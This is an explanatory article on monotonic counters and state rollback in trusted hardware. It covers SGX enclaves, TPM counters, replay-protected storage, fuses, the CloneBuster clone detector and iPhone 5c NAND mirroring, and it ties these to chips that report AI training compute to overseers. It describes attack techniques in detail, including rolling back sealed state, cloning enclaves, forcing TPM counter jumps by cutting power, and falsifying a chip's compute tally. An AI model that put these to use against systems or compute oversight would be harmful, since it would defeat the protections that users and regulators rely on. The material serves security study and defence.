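# Monotonic counters, state rollback and reporting gaps in trusted hardware

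## Sealed state, signed reports and the problem of freshness

Trusted hardware means processors and security chips that protect a program or a key from the rest of the machine, and even from the people who run the machine. Phones use it to keep out unauthorised applications, and many multiplayer games use it against cheating, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have AI chips use the same technology to report how much computing they have done.

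A protected program must save its state to survive a restart, but the disk that holds the saved copy is outside the protection. Authenticated encryption keeps the copy secret and lets the program detect any changes, but it does not show whether the copy is the most recent one. The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a stored number that can go up but never down.

### Enclaves, sealing and attestation

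An enclave is a program that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). The operating system loads the enclave's code into a reserved, encrypted region of memory, and the processor records which pages belong to which enclave. If other software tries to read or write one of those pages, the processor aborts the attempt. The operating system still decides when the enclave starts and stops, and which files it receives. Newer designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, protect a whole virtual machine in a similar way. Together these are called trusted execution environments, or TEEs. *CHIMERA* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for recovering crashed servers that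 runs on TDX, reports that the problem of saved state is common to all TEEs.

An enclave's working memory does not outlast the enclave. To keep data, the enclave seals it by encrypting and authenticating it under a key bound to the device, then hands the result to the operating system for storage. In SGX the key depends on the machine, so sealed data cannot be opened on another one. The key also depends on either a hash of the enclave's code, which lets only the same program open the data, or the identity of its developer, which lets any enclave from that developer on that machine open it.

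Sealing serves the enclave itself. To convince a remote party, the device needs a signing key, a private number that stays inside the chip. Anyone can check the chip's signatures with the matching public key. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a registry of these public keys and each chip's owner. They prefer that the chip generate the key pair itself, because creating the key elsewhere, copying it in and then deleting the original is less secure.

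Attestation is a statement, signed with a device's key, about what the device is and what software it runs. In SGX, a special system enclave signs the program's hash and the developer's identity. The checker then compares that hash with the hash of the program it expects. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the term "deployment integrity" for the resulting assurance that software is running unaltered on a chip.

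Many machines also contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or firmware module that holds keys, counters and measurements, which are hashes of the software the machine has loaded. O'Gara and colleagues give two reasons for keeping cryptography in a separate module like this. A key is harder to steal through a flaw in the main processor, and a small component has less room for hidden vulnerabilities. They also warn that if someone corrupts the data on its way into the module, the output is untrustworthy even though the module processed it correctly. This applies to every signature, because a valid signature shows which key produced a message but not whether the message is true.

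### Integrity without freshness

Saved data has integrity if nobody has altered it since the enclave wrote it, and freshness if it is also the latest version the enclave wrote. Sealing provides integrity but does not guarantee freshness, as Liu and colleagues and Briongos and colleagues both stress.

An operating system can roll back an enclave's sealed state whatever cipher protects it. Suppose an enclave saves seven successive states, *s*₁ to *s*₇, as files *c*₁ to *c*₇, all sealed under the same key *K*. Opening *c*₃ with *K* always yields *s*₃, even after the enclave has written *c*₇, and the operating system can keep copies of all seven files. After a restart, the enclave has only its code, *K* and whichever file the operating system supplies. If that file is *c*₃, the enclave's inputs are identical, bit for bit, to those of an honest restart just after the third save. The enclave therefore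 behaves identically in both cases (or, if it draws random numbers, with identical odds), so no check inside it can accept the honest restart and refuse the dishonest one.

Stronger encryption does not help the enclave detect an old state. Neither does a version number inside the state, because *c*₃ contains an authentic 3 and the enclave has no record of the 7 to compare it with. A date inside the state helps a little if the enclave has a clock it can trust, but an old date may only mean that nothing has needed saving since.

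In a rollback attack, an attacker gives an enclave an old but validly sealed state. Briongos and colleagues note that in a payment application, the attacker can restore an earlier balance and spend the same coins more than once. State continuity rules out this attack by guaranteeing that after any stop, the program resumes from exactly the last state it reached. For this, the enclave needs at least one input at restart that the operating system can neither choose nor roll back.

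### What a nonce proves

Signed messages can also be out of date. A reply that a chip signed in March still carries a valid signature in October, so an owner who kept it could send it again. The standard defence is a nonce, a fresh random number that the checker sends with its question. The chip includes the nonce in its reply and signs the whole reply. Nobody could have known the number in advance, so the checker learns that the chip signed the reply after the question was sent. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar method for locating chips, in which a server sends a unique message, the chip signs and returns it, and the server uses the round-trip time to work out the chip's maximum distance.

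A nonce shows that a report was signed after the nonce was issued, but not how old the data in the report is. Suppose an overseer (whoever receives and checks the reports, perhaps a regulator or a treaty body) asks a chip how many hours of work it has done. The true tally is 900, but the owner has already restarted the enclave from an old sealed file in which the tally was 40. The enclave signs the figure 40 together with the overseer's new nonce, using its genuine key. The signature and nonce are both valid, and so is the attestation, because the owner changed the enclave's data but not its code. Asking again with another nonce returns the same 40.

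The overseer's own records may reveal the drop. If the last recorded figure for this chip was 700, the drop to 40 is obvious. But if it was 30, then 40 looks like an ordinary increase, and the overseer has no reason to look further.

### The monotonic counter

A monotonic counter gives the enclave an input that the operating system does not choose. In the usual scheme, which Liu and colleagues call the most popular and general approach to rollback, the enclave raises the counter at each save and seals the new value together with the state. At restart it compares the sealed value with the counter. If the file *c*₃ contains the number 3 and the counter is at 7, the enclave can refuse to continue. The argument from identical inputs no longer applies, because the counter reading is now one of the inputs.

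For the scheme to work, the counter must only rise. If the owner could set it back to 3, the old file would match again. A counter that wraps round to zero after its highest value fails in the same way.

It must also survive loss of power. Ordinary memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the owner controls the power. O'Gara and colleagues advise designers to allow for an attacker who deliberately cuts the power during a write, which makes this requirement harder to meet.

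Finally, the enclave must have an authenticated channel to the counter and accept readings only through it. The counter often sits in a different component, so its value has to pass through software or wiring under the owner's control. If the operating system could supply the reading itself, it would report 3. A signature alone doesn't prevent this, because the operating system could replay a genuine signed reading saved when the counter stood at 3. The signed reading must therefore include a nonce from the enclave. This nonce is enough because the counter can't be returned to an earlier state. The channel can also be secured physically. O'Gara and colleagues, writing about protected memory in general, suggest connecting it only to the one component meant to use it.

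### A chip in its owner's hands

Governments have begun to impose duties based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. A 2023 United States executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the American, European and British arrangements have all relied on figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

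Signed reports from the chips would be one way to do this. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a version in which a dedicated processor on the device produces verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and what it will do. Any claim about what a chip has done over months depends on stored state, so the problem of freshness applies to it too.

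The chip sits in a data centre owned by the party under scrutiny. The overseer, perhaps in another country, holds the chip's public key. The owner controls the chip's power supply, disks and network connection, so the overseer sees only the signed reports that the owner lets through. O'Gara and colleagues also want reports to disclose only tightly specified data, to protect developers' trade secrets and governments' military secrets.

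The owner may therefore be the adversary. CNAS uses that word as computer security does, for anyone who tries to get round the mechanism, including a company that is only evading a rule. An owner has possession of the hardware, and the same report warns that commercial versions of the technology do not typically aim to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying limits on AI training, treated it as agreed among hardware specialists that unlimited physical access allows an attacker to undermine attestation, and for that reason proposed inspecting a random sample of chips. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, have the same worry about keys stored on the chip. They propose recognising a chip by its physical characteristics instead, and report up to 100% accuracy, though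 in small-scale tests.

Counters don't help against an attacker who has extracted the signing key, because that attacker can sign any counter value with any nonce. Rollback is much easier, since it requires only control of the operating system and an old state file, not the key. Counters therefore block an easy way to produce a false report, while the harder ways have to be addressed by tamper protection. The counter itself also needs some of that protection, because the guarantee that it only rises depends on how hard the hardware is to alter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives resetting a FLOP counter as an example of what an attacker might attempt by physical tampering.

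### Minimal, covert and open adversaries

The protection needed depends on the owner, and CNAS distinguishes three contexts for AI chips: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. In a minimally adversarial context, the owner has little will or means to attack the hardware. An example is a firm that might slightly misstate a figure if ordinary software allowed it but would never cut open a chip. Against such an owner, remote reports backed by attestation may be sufficient. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* predicts that such reports will deter most of the parties it considers.

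A covert adversary is willing to cheat if it can avoid being caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies this idea, from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, to agreements on AI. Let *p* be the probability of detection, *C* the loss from being caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating. Cheating is not worthwhile when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. The detection method can be weak if the cheating has to happen often. If each act of tampering has an independent 5% chance of discovery, fifty acts carry a 92% chance of at least one discovery. This reasoning supports using tamper-evident hardware, on which an attack leaves marks that an inspector can find. CNAS thinks such hardware could be sufficient where occasional inspections are possible. Ansari also prefers it to pursuing absolute tamper-proofing, with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections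 as the model.

An open adversary does not mind discovery, so the same 92% does not deter it. It can attack as often as it likes, by any method, and only hardware that withstands the attack will stop it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) covers both kinds of adversary. The main threat it considers is a billion-dollar project that tries to unlock chips in secret, and its more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that holds the chips and attacks them openly.

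The levels classify adversaries by conduct, whereas Ansari's separate scheme sorts them into commercial, non-state and nation-state actors. The two do not line up, since the same state can be covert while it belongs to an agreement and open after it leaves. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* holds that even in the worst case the members of an agreement want to stay covert. That seems right as long as membership is worth more to them than the gain from cheating. It gives little reassurance about a government that is preparing to leave or expects no penalty.

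A covert owner wants its signed reports to look ordinary. It will avoid a visible fall in the counter value, and if it must leave a gap, it will prefer one that could be explained by a power failure or a broken network card. An open owner can unplug the reporting line and keep computing. Counters do not prevent this, and the overseer stops receiving reports. Constraining such an owner requires a mechanism that stops the chip from working, like the operating licences in CNAS's proposal, which the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew at intervals.

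## How rollback and cloning attacks work

An operating system can attack an enclave by rolling it back to an old file or by running several copies of it at once, which is called cloning. Either attack can produce a fork, in which different parties deal with different histories of what they believe is one program. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) count both as rollback in *ROTE*, but the distinction is useful because a monotonic counter can block old files and still leave an enclave open to cloning.

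### Rolling back a balance or an attempt limit

Matetic and colleagues explain rollback with the example of a bank account. An SGX enclave holds the balance and approves a payment only if the balance covers it. The attacker owns the account, which contains 300, and controls the operating system.

| Step | What the attacker does | What reaches the enclave | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays 100 to User 1 | A request that the balance of 300 covers | 200 |
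| 2 | Pays 200 to User 2 | A request that the balance of 200 covers | 0 |
| 3 | Restarts the enclave with the file from before step 1 | A validly sealed file with a balance of 300 | 300 |
| 4 | Pays 100 to User 3 | A request that the balance of 300 covers | 200 |

The processor protects the enclave's memory while the enclave runs, so the attacker needs the restart in step 3 to change the balance. By the end, the three users have received 400 from an account that held 300, and the enclave would approve another 200. The attacker can repeat the restart as often as it likes.

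The restart resets only the enclave's record, so the payments to Users 1 and 2 are not reversed. Anyone who saw all three payments could add them up and discover the fraud, but each user sees only their own.

A limit on password attempts fails in the same way. Suppose an enclave erases a secret after ten wrong guesses in a row and seals the failure count after each guess. The attacker copies the sealed file while the count is 0, makes nine wrong guesses, and restarts the enclave from the copy. The enclave then allows nine more. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 1,112 rounds to try them all. The enclave enforces its limit correctly in every round, but each round starts from a file that records no failures.

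In both examples, the attacker gains by erasing the record of something that happened, as the chip's owner did with the tally of 900 hours.

### Running several copies

SGX prevents an attacker from copying an enclave while it runs, because the processor will not assign one enclave's encrypted memory pages to another. But the operating system can still load the same program several times, and Briongos and colleagues found that only the machine's resources limit the number of copies. All copies on a machine have the same code and developer, so they have the same sealing key and can open what the others have sealed. If a user attests one copy and gives it a secret, and that copy seals the secret, every other copy can read it. Intel acknowledges that SGX has no mechanism for telling such copies apart.

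In the bank example, the attacker could start two copies from the latest file, with a balance of 300. One copy pays 300 to User 1 while the other pays 300 to User 2. If each copy checks a monotonic counter when it starts, both checks succeed because the file is current.

The attack works only if the copies overlap. If the second copy starts after the first has paid and saved its new state, the counter forces it to load the new file, with a balance of 0. When a counter is in use, the attacker therefore has to run both copies between two saves.

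BI-SGX, an open-source system for computing on private data, shows how a fork can get past a counter. Its enclave seals each data item and sends it to an outside database, which stores it under an index number. The original version did not seal the index with the item, so the operating system could answer a request for one item with another. Jangid and colleagues, who found this flaw, proposed raising a counter for each new item and sealing the counter's value with the data as its index.

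Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, built the repaired version of BI-SGX and forked it. Suppose the counter stands at 7. The attacker starts two copies of the enclave and gives each a different data item. The attacker pauses the first copy to raise the counter until the other has raised it too, so both copies then read 9. They seal different items under index 9, and the operating system can answer a request for item 9 with either one. The counter worked correctly, but the enclave's design wrongly assumed that nothing else would raise it between the enclave's increment and its read. The developers of BI-SGX agreed to take cloning into account in later releases.

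### The study of 72 applications

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found that 14 (19%) were vulnerable to cloning. They sort the attacks on these 14 into three classes, A, B and C.

Class A covers five databases that keep the information for checking their data only in working memory. The attacker starts two copies of the database and connects one client to each. Client A stores a value, client B updates it, and client A then reads the value and gets its own old one. Both clients have genuine attestations of their enclaves, because attestation identifies the program but not the particular copy.

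Class B consists of seven applications, including BI-SGX, that seal their state to survive a restart. The attacker starts two copies of the enclave from the same saved state, lets a client update a value through one, and then connects the client to the other. The client assumes the enclave has crashed and restarted, attests it again, and receives the old value. The result is the same as in a rollback, though the attacker has not given either copy an old file.

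The two applications in class C, X-Search and PrivaTube, hide who made each request by mixing the requests of many users. An attacker can find out who sent a request, without using old data, by giving each user a separate copy of the application and seeing which copy the request came from.

Of the 14 applications open to cloning, three (BI-SGX, NeXUS and ShieldStore) used counters to prevent rollback. Another seven do not seal their state, so an attacker has nothing to roll back. The remaining four had no protection against either attack. Across all 72 applications, the study lists 16 that rely on a counter to stop rollback, so most of those were not open to cloning. Databases were the most vulnerable category, with nine of 14 open to cloning.

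Most of the applications that resisted cloning either gave the attacker nothing to gain from it or relied on a trusted third party. Eleven used a third party, which in nine cases was a decentralised ledger such as a blockchain. One application, Proof of Luck, reserves every monotonic counter on the machine when it starts, which prevents a second copy from starting, along with any other program that needs a counter.

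The 72 applications came from two public lists of SGX papers and projects. The team left out libraries, frameworks and projects without documentation, and judged each application from its published description and, where available, its source code. They counted an application as vulnerable only if an attacker could exploit its state in a meaningful way, so merely stopping it did not count.

Of the 72 applications, 42 had no complete open-source implementation, so much of the classification is based on descriptions of designs. The team reports implementing one attack, on a version of BI-SGX to which it had added the proposed counter. The lists also contain many research prototypes, so the 19% is a share of published designs, and the share among enclaves in commercial use could be higher or lower.

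### Detecting copies through the processor's cache

The usual remedy for cloning relies on trusted third parties, but Briongos and Soriente argue that these are hard to find in practice. Even a group of machines that keep counters for one another, as Matetic and colleagues propose, needs protection against cloning while it is being set up. Briongos and Soriente's detector, CloneBuster, lets an enclave look for copies of itself without a third party.

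CloneBuster detects copies of an enclave through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all the programs on a machine share. Each copy fills the same part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly measures how long that data takes to read. The data from two copies does not fit in that part together, so each copy pushes out some of the other's data, and the slower reads reveal the other copy. The operating system controls some of the address bits that decide where data goes in the cache, which could let it keep two copies apart. To prevent this, CloneBuster monitors all 16 groups of cache locations that the operating system could choose.

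Briongos and colleagues report that CloneBuster achieved an F1 score of up to 0.99, even alongside a program that uses the cache heavily. The F1 score combines missed copies and false alarms into one number, and a perfect detector scores 1. In tests on BI-SGX with such a program running, CloneBuster missed 0.04% of copies and raised a false alarm in 0.15% of cases. It slowed applications by 4 to 5% on average. These results are strong, but they come from one model of server processor. With a 0.15% false alarm rate, an enclave that ran the check a thousand times a day would also raise more than one false alarm a day.

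CloneBuster detects clones through the cache, so it cannot detect a rollback in which a single enclave starts from an old file. It needs a monotonic counter to catch rollbacks. It also detects only clones that run on the same machine.

An operating system may also be able to hide a copy. Enclaves in the first version of SGX have no precise clock, so CloneBuster measures time with a second thread that only counts. If the operating system slows that thread, a slow read can appear fast. The 2023 version did not handle this attack, though Briongos and Soriente believe an alarm for abnormal readings would. They also leave open whether CloneBuster can detect every strategy in which the operating system interrupts the copies only occasionally.

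CloneBuster also needs to know the exact layout of the processor's cache, and a dishonest cloud provider could misreport the processor model. Briongos and Soriente set this case aside, arguing that a provider would not risk its reputation. Their assumption is reasonable when an intruder has taken over a cloud company's machines, but it is much less reassuring when an overseer wants to check the machine's owner.

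An owner could also exploit CloneBuster's false alarms to halt an enclave and blame other software for the interference. In the tests, an operating system that overwrote more than 768 of the 2,048 cache lines that CloneBuster watches always triggered the alarm. The developer decides how the enclave responds to an alarm, and the natural choice is to stop it, which prevents a fork.

### Resetting an iPhone's passcode counter

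An attacker with physical access can roll back a device without controlling its operating system. In 2016 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) could not unlock an iPhone 5c it had recovered from a terrorist suspect. The phone imposed growing delays after repeated wrong passcodes, and its owner could set it to erase all data after ten. Several experts suggested copying the phone's flash memory, where it stored its data, and restoring the copy after each set of guesses. The FBI's director, James Comey, said this didn't work.

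*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) showed that restoring an iPhone 5c's flash memory from a copy allows more passcode attempts. Skorobogatov removed the flash chip, copied its contents and reconnected it to the phone through a socket. He could then enter six passcodes before a one-minute delay began, restore the original contents and enter six more. The parts cost less than 100 dollars.

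Each round took about 90 seconds, so he calculated that trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 40 hours. Preparing duplicate chips in advance would halve the time to about 20 hours. A six-digit code would take about three months.

The attack left the phone's encryption intact. Skorobogatov could not test codes on a faster computer, because each guess had to go through the phone's own processor, which contains a key that software cannot read. But the phone kept its count of failed attempts in flash memory, so he could keep guessing by restoring the memory, which also restored the earlier count.

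Removing the flash memory chip could destroy it, and rewriting wears it out. Trying every four-digit passcode on the original chip would take up to 1,667 rewrites, which such chips can usually survive. Trying every six-digit passcode would take more than 160,000 and would probably ruin the chip, though using duplicate chips avoids that problem. Skorobogatov recommended that manufacturers authenticate the connection to the memory and that users choose longer passcodes.

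Apple's newer phones keep the attempt count away from the main flash memory. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a separate security processor, present in iPhones from the 5s onwards, with its own storage on a dedicated connection. In the older of these models, the storage is a simple memory chip with no security features, so its protection depends mainly on how it is attached. Apple does not present this design as a response to Skorobogatov, and the 5s was already on sale when he published.

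Devices first released in autumn 2020 or later have a separate storage chip that counts passcode attempts itself. The chip raises the count before it checks a passcode. If the count passes the limit, which is ten on an iPhone, the chip erases the secret needed to read the user's data. A correct passcode resets the count to zero, so this is not strictly a monotonic counter. Restoring the main flash memory does not affect the count, because it is stored in the separate chip.

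## Counters in a single machine: TPMs, protected storage and Intel's withdrawn SGX counters

Apple designs both the phone and the storage chip that counts passcode attempts. On an ordinary PC or server, a program has to use whatever counter the machine contains. That could be in the TPM, the storage drive, the flash chip that holds the startup firmware, an add-on security chip or a row of fuses inside a processor. For a few years Intel also offered a counter service for SGX enclaves, but later removed it from Linux.

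### Wear and the endurance sum

A monotonic counter has to keep its value when power is lost, so it needs non-volatile memory, usually flash or something similar. Each rewrite slightly damages a memory cell, and manufacturers often rate such cells for about 100,000 writes. A counter that rewrites the same cell every second reaches that rating in about 28 hours. At one write a minute it takes about 69 days, and at one an hour about 11 years.

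An AI chip that raises its counter once for each hourly report would probably be obsolete before the cell wore out, but a payment enclave that saves its state every second could wear out the cell in a weekend. Many cells outlast their rating, which is what the manufacturer is willing to promise, but a designer can't rely on that.

Wear levelling, which spreads the writes over many cells, extends the life of the counter. With 1,000 cells in rotation, the counter that lasted 28 hours would last a little over three years. The counter can also keep its value in ordinary memory and copy it to non-volatile memory only occasionally, but then a power failure can destroy the latest value.

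A worn cell may fail without any error message. If the counter sticks at 7, every later save carries the number 7, and an enclave will accept any of those files as the latest. The remedy is to read the value back after each write and stop if it is wrong. *Failure mode of protected storage with faulty NV counters* (Anton, 2022) quotes a message describing such a fix in Trusted Firmware-M, open-source security firmware for small Arm processors. The fix should detect worn-out flash when it happens, and the developers were considering adding wear levelling later.

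An owner could also wear out a counter on purpose by incrementing it as fast as the hardware allows. Limiting the rate of increments slows this down, but it slows legitimate programs too.

### TPM 1.2 counters

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body, writes the TPM standard. The older version, TPM 1.2, has 32-bit counters and commands to create, increment and read them. The standard requires a counter to withstand one increment every five seconds for seven years, or about 44 million increments in total. A chip may limit software to roughly that rate.

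After each restart, software can increment only the first counter it chooses until the machine restarts again. Several programs on one machine therefore have to share a counter, for instance through a service that keeps a separate count for each program and protects its records with the hardware counter.

A plain read of a TPM counter returns a value without a signature. To trust that value, an enclave needs the TPM to sign a record of the exchange that includes the enclave's nonce.

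### TPM 2.0 counters

In TPM 2.0, a user can reserve a small area of the chip's non-volatile memory as a counter. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) specifies that this area holds a 64-bit number that only the increment command can change. Users can create as many counters as the chip has room for. At a thousand increments a second, a counter would take more than 500 million years to run out.

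Software can read the counter directly or ask the TPM for a signed reading. The signed reading includes a field for data chosen by the caller, such as a nonce. The TPM can also check the counter before it allows the use of a key. Arthur, Challener and Goldman's *NV Indexes* gives the example of a key that works only while a counter keeps its current value. Raising the counter once revokes the key permanently, because the counter can never return to the old value.

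An owner cannot lower a counter by deleting it and creating a new one, because TCG requires the first increment of a new counter to produce a value higher than any that a counter with the same name has ever held. The TPM can enforce this by storing the highest value of any deleted counter. If an owner deletes a counter that stands at 500 and creates another, the first increment gives at least 501.

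Counters can still be deleted, which can help an attacker. Clearing the TPM removes every counter created with the owner's authorisation, so a program may find that the counter it relies on no longer exists. On ChromeOS devices, startup firmware from the open-source project coreboot creates a counter that survives a clear, so that the device can lock data to the counter's value when a company moves the device back to an older version of the system.

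An attacker might also replace a counter with one at the same address that has looser rules about who can raise it. TPM 2.0 gives each memory area a name, computed as a hash of its address, type and access rules. A key whose use depends on the counter refers to this name, so a counter with different rules fails the check. An enclave that reads the counter directly should also check the name, or it could receive a validly signed value from the wrong counter.

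Access rules also matter for the original counter, because an operating system that has the password can raise the counter at any time. Doing so makes the latest file look old, and the enclave will then refuse to open it. The operating system cannot use this to make an old file look current.

### TPM counters that survive power cuts by jumping

A normal TPM 2.0 counter writes to non-volatile memory at every increment. Arthur and colleagues note that a TPM may reject frequent writes to limit wear, and the standard defines an error code for this. TCG considers frequent updates generally incompatible with the memory TPMs use.

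TPM 2.0 offers a hybrid counter, which keeps its working value in ordinary memory because that memory doesn't wear out. The TPM copies the value to non-volatile memory at an orderly shutdown and whenever the lowest binary digits, in a number set by the manufacturer, all return to zero. With 12 digits, the TPM makes a copy once every 4,096 increments. A cell rated for 100,000 writes would then support about 410 million increments, or 13 years at one per second.

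If the power fails without an orderly shutdown, the working value is lost and the saved copy may be too low. The TPM then sets the counter to the highest value it could have reached before the next scheduled copy. In TCG's example, converted to decimal, the saved value is 95,137 and the next copy was due at 98,304, so the counter restarts at 98,303.

The true value before the power cut could have been anything from 95,137 to 98,303. The counter hasn't gone down, but it's impossible to tell from the jump of 3,166 how many increments took place, and there may have been none. If the counter was at 98,303 when the power failed, somebody may already have read the same value that it shows after the restart.

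Another power cut straight afterwards leaves the counter at 98,303. If someone raises it once before the next power cut, it reaches 98,304, which the TPM saves, and the power cut then moves it to 102,399. With this setting, an owner who controls the power can add up to 4,095 to the count with each such power cut without doing the work that the counter is supposed to record.

Zimmerman explains in *tpm*, a note attached to a Linux kernel change, what happens when a TPM 2.0 loses power without receiving a shutdown command. The TPM may lose unsaved state, and it also raises the counter it uses to detect password guessing. When that counter gets high enough, the TPM locks the user out. The change made Linux send the shutdown command, which prevents accidental lockouts. An owner can still cut the power deliberately, but doing so too often makes the TPM hard to use.

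Other activity can add to the wear on a TPM's storage. One firmware TPM can save its clock about four times whenever Linux asks it for random numbers, which by default happens once a minute. That comes to about two million writes a year. If every write went to the same cell, a cell rated for 100,000 writes would reach that limit in 17 days.

### Protected blocks in storage devices

A replay-protected memory block is a small area of storage, common in the flash chips of phones and embedded boards and also found in some solid-state drives. Some processors run a TPM as firmware with no storage of its own and keep the TPM's data in such a block.

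The block relies on a secret key shared with the machine's trusted firmware. The manufacturer, or the firmware on first use, writes the key into the storage device once, and no command can read or change it afterwards. The device has a 32-bit write counter. To write to the block, the firmware sends the new data with the current counter value and an authentication code computed with the key. The device checks the code and the value, stores the data and raises the counter by one.

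If the operating system records this message and resends it later, the device rejects it because it contains the old counter value. The operating system cannot change that value, because it cannot compute the new authentication code this would require. To read the block, the firmware sends a nonce, and the device returns the data with the nonce and an authentication code, so the firmware also rejects an old reply.

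Skorobogatov could roll back the iPhone 5c because its flash chip accepted any data he wrote to it. A replay-protected block would have rejected those writes. An attacker could still try to open the storage package and alter the memory cells behind its controller, but this is much harder than copying a chip through its normal connections.

An enclave can store its latest version number, or a hash of its latest state, in the block. The write counter also serves as a monotonic counter, although it rises with every write to the block, whichever program requested it. Once the counter reaches its maximum of about 4.3 billion, the device accepts no more writes. That would take 136 years at one write a second, so the flash will normally wear out first.

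The protection depends heavily on the key, because anyone who has it can write old data back into the block with a fresh authentication code, and the write counter will go up as usual. Setup can also be a weakness if the firmware automatically installs its key in any blank storage device, since an owner can then swap in a new device and start again from zero. A secure design doesn't install the key after the machine has left the factory, even though that makes repairs harder.

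### Counters in startup flash and small security chips

The flash chip that holds a computer's startup firmware can also contain replay-protected counters, typically four of 32 bits each. Here too, the manufacturer installs a secret key that nobody can change. The firmware derives a temporary key from it after each power-up and uses that to authenticate its commands. An increment command must include the current value, so sending the same command twice raises the counter only once. A read request carries a nonce, which the chip returns with the counter's value and an authentication code.

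These counters serve a single purpose and don't require the chip to have general-purpose protected storage. But they are wired to the processor or chipset, so a program can use one only if the firmware offers it as a service. Few enclaves can access one directly.

Makers of connected devices often add a small security chip that holds keys. Microchip's *Counter Command* describes one such chip, which has two monotonic counters that stop at 2,097,151. Further increments return an error, so the counters never wrap round to zero. A counter incremented once an hour would last about 239 years, but one incremented every second would reach its limit in 24 days.

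The Microchip counter is designed never to lose a count if power fails during an increment, though in some cases it may rise by more than one. TPM hybrid counters are also designed to overcount rather than lose a count. If it is unclear whether an increment finished, counting it twice is safer than missing it, because a missed increment could let an old state match the counter again.

A smaller chip, described in Microchip's *Monotonic Counter*, has one counter that stops at 10,000. It would run out in 14 months if incremented hourly. The host can read and increment the counter freely, or attach it to a secret key to limit how many times the key can be used. The chip enforces that limit itself, so the host does not have to check it.

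### Fuses

A fuse is a tiny element on a chip that a strong current changes permanently. Each fuse stores one bit, which can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Ordinary binary counting doesn't work with fuses, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would require two ones to turn back into zeros.

A fuse counter therefore burns one fuse for each step, and its value is the number of burnt fuses. A chip with 4,096 fuses set aside for counting could record one event an hour for only about 171 days, whereas 12 bits of rewritable memory can count to 4,095 repeatedly. Designers therefore mostly use fuses for events that happen a few dozen times in a chip's life, such as major firmware updates, and some proposals use them to count licences.

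Fuses need no battery, database or secret key, and the count is stored on the same chip as the logic that reads it. Software cannot lower the count, and restoring a burnt fuse would require physically altering the chip. However, an owner who can issue the command to burn fuses could use them all early. Whether that helps the owner depends on what the chip does when none are left. If it stops working, the owner loses the use of the chip and gains nothing.

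### The counters compared

The owner in the table's last column controls the operating system and the power supply and can block messages to or from any counter outside the processor, but has not opened any chips or learned any keys.

| Counter | How software raises it | How software reads it securely | What limits its use | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM 1.2 | Increment command, for one counter per restart | Signed record of the exchange, with a nonce | About one increment every five seconds | Delete it, but a new one starts higher |
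| TPM 2.0, normal | Increment command | Signed reading with a nonce | Wear and rate limits | Delete it, but a new one starts higher |
| TPM 2.0, hybrid | Increment command, mostly in ordinary memory | Signed reading with a nonce | Jumps after power cuts | Also force jumps by cutting the power |
| Protected storage block | Any authenticated write | Authenticated reply with a nonce | Flash wear, and about 4.3 billion writes | Swap the device, if setup allows it |
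| Startup flash | Authenticated increment | Authenticated reply with a nonce | Flash wear, and access only through firmware | Swap the chip, if setup allows it |
| Small security chip | Increment command | Depends on how the device connects it | A fixed maximum, such as 10,000 | Use up the count |
| Fuses | Burning one more fuse | Directly, inside the same chip | The number of fuses | Use up the fuses, if allowed to burn them |
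| SGX platform services | Request to Intel's service enclave | Authenticated session with the service enclave | Many steps and a write to chipset storage | Destroy every counter on the machine |

This owner can never lower an existing counter. The most it can do is remove the counter, use it up or increase it, so the designer of a protected program must decide in advance how the program will respond to each.

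### How the SGX counter service worked

The SGX processor extensions include no monotonic counter, although some of Intel's intended uses needed one. For example, an enclave enforcing a film licence that allows ten viewings has to know how many have already taken place. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, a 2017 white paper by Cen and Zhang, describes how Intel provided counters on its sixth- and seventh-generation processors.

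Intel based its SGX counters on the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small separate computer in the chipset that runs its own firmware and has storage protected against replay. The engine had too few resources to serve many enclaves at once, so Intel wrote a special enclave, the Platform Service Enclave, which handled requests from applications and used the engine only to protect its own records.

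The service enclave and the management engine first verified each other's identity with a key-exchange protocol, which checked their certificates and established shared secrets. They did this once and saved the secrets, then set up a new encrypted session each time the service started.

The service enclave could hold many counters, each with its own unique identifier and a rule about which program or developer could use it. It kept them in a database outside its protected memory and sent a hash of the whole database to the management engine. An increment worked as follows:

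1. The application enclave opened an authenticated session with the service enclave and asked it to raise a particular counter.
2. The service enclave read that counter's entry and the hashes needed to check it, then computed the hash of the whole database from them.
3. It fetched the hash saved in the management engine and compared the two.
4. If they matched, it raised the counter, computed a new hash and updated the database.
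5. It sent the new hash to the management engine, which stored it.

The database was a hash tree, in which each hash covers the two below it, so the service enclave could check one counter without rereading all the others. With eight counters, it computed three hashes instead of seven.

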